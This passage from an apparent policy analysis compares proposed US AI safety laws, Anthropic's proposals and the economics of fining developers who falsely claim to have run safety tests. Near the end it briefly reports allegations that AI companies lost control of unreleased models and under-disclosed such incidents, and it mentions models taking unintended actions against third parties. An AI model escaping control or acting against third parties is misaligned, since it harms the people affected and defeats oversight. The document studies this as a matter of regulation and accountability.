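Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In the running example, a check before release reduces the fine needed for deterrence to about $5 million, but only if reviewers have enough time to do it properly.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the pre-release checks in another federal proposal would constrain companies only to the extent that the government has the capacity to carry them out. It suggests that with about five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch.

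The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the government do the testing. Evaluators who worked inside a company could watch a test instead of reading about it a year later, and the company would not choose them. This would raise the detection rate more than any number of yearly audits based on the same records. The evaluators might still become too friendly with the staff, so they would probably need to rotate between companies.

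The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability could cost a developer far more than a capped fine after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but nothing for skipping a test if no harm followed. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which gives no penalty amounts, the bill would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three, but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

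Some audits may begin sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

### What Anthropic has proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. Publishing the review would make it harder for a company to hide a bad finding.

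A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public in October. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring the government to go to court first protects companies from political misuse better than the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders do, but a dangerous model could remain in use until the court ruled. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and that it would rewrite it.

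In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Such a wait could make lying less valuable, though it would not punish it. A developer has little reason to skip a two-week test if it has to wait 60 days anyway. If a wait before public release removed the $19 million gained by releasing earlier, lying would save only the $1 million cost of the test. A fine of just over $10 million would then deter the lie at a 10% chance of being fined. Amodei's wait applies to building new models, so it would reduce the gain only from lies told to start that work sooner.

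David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Compulsory audits and waiting periods do cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups from audits, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would soon cross them.

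### The case against stronger deterrence

Heavier penalties could lead companies to say less and to be vaguer. Evidence from securities law supports this concern. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress shielded many of them from investor suits in 1995. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies sued by shareholders disclosed less afterwards.

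But the threat of a lawsuit can also make companies more open. In 1994, Douglas Skinner found that companies were especially likely to announce large earnings disappointments early, and argued that they did so partly to avoid claims that they had hidden bad news. The effect on openness therefore depends on whether the law punishes omissions as well as false statements. If developers had to report whether they ran each required test in full, shortened it or skipped it, and faced the same fine for leaving a test out of the report as for lying about it, they could not avoid the fine by saying less.

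Legal caution can also discourage employees from discussing problems openly. A safety researcher might write in an email, "I'm not sure we finished this test." If that email could become evidence in a $250 million case, the company's lawyers may tell staff to stop writing such emails. The company would then be less likely to notice its own mistakes, and auditors would have fewer records to read.

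Aviation has one way to reduce this effect. Since the 1970s, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI developers could protect employees who reported forgetting a test, while the company would still face the full fine if it then claimed to have run the test.

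Supporters of tougher rules rely mostly on recent incidents. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that audits should be compulsory and independent. If a court accepts California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 such incidents, that would support the groups' argument about transparency. It would not show how often developers claim to have run tests that they skipped, which nobody has measured.

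If companies rarely lie about safety, large fines would mostly make honest companies more cautious. Regular audits would still be useful, because they would show how common false claims are. A legislature could start with compulsory audits and a fine of three times what the company gained from the lie, and add advance checks or longer delays if auditors found many lies.
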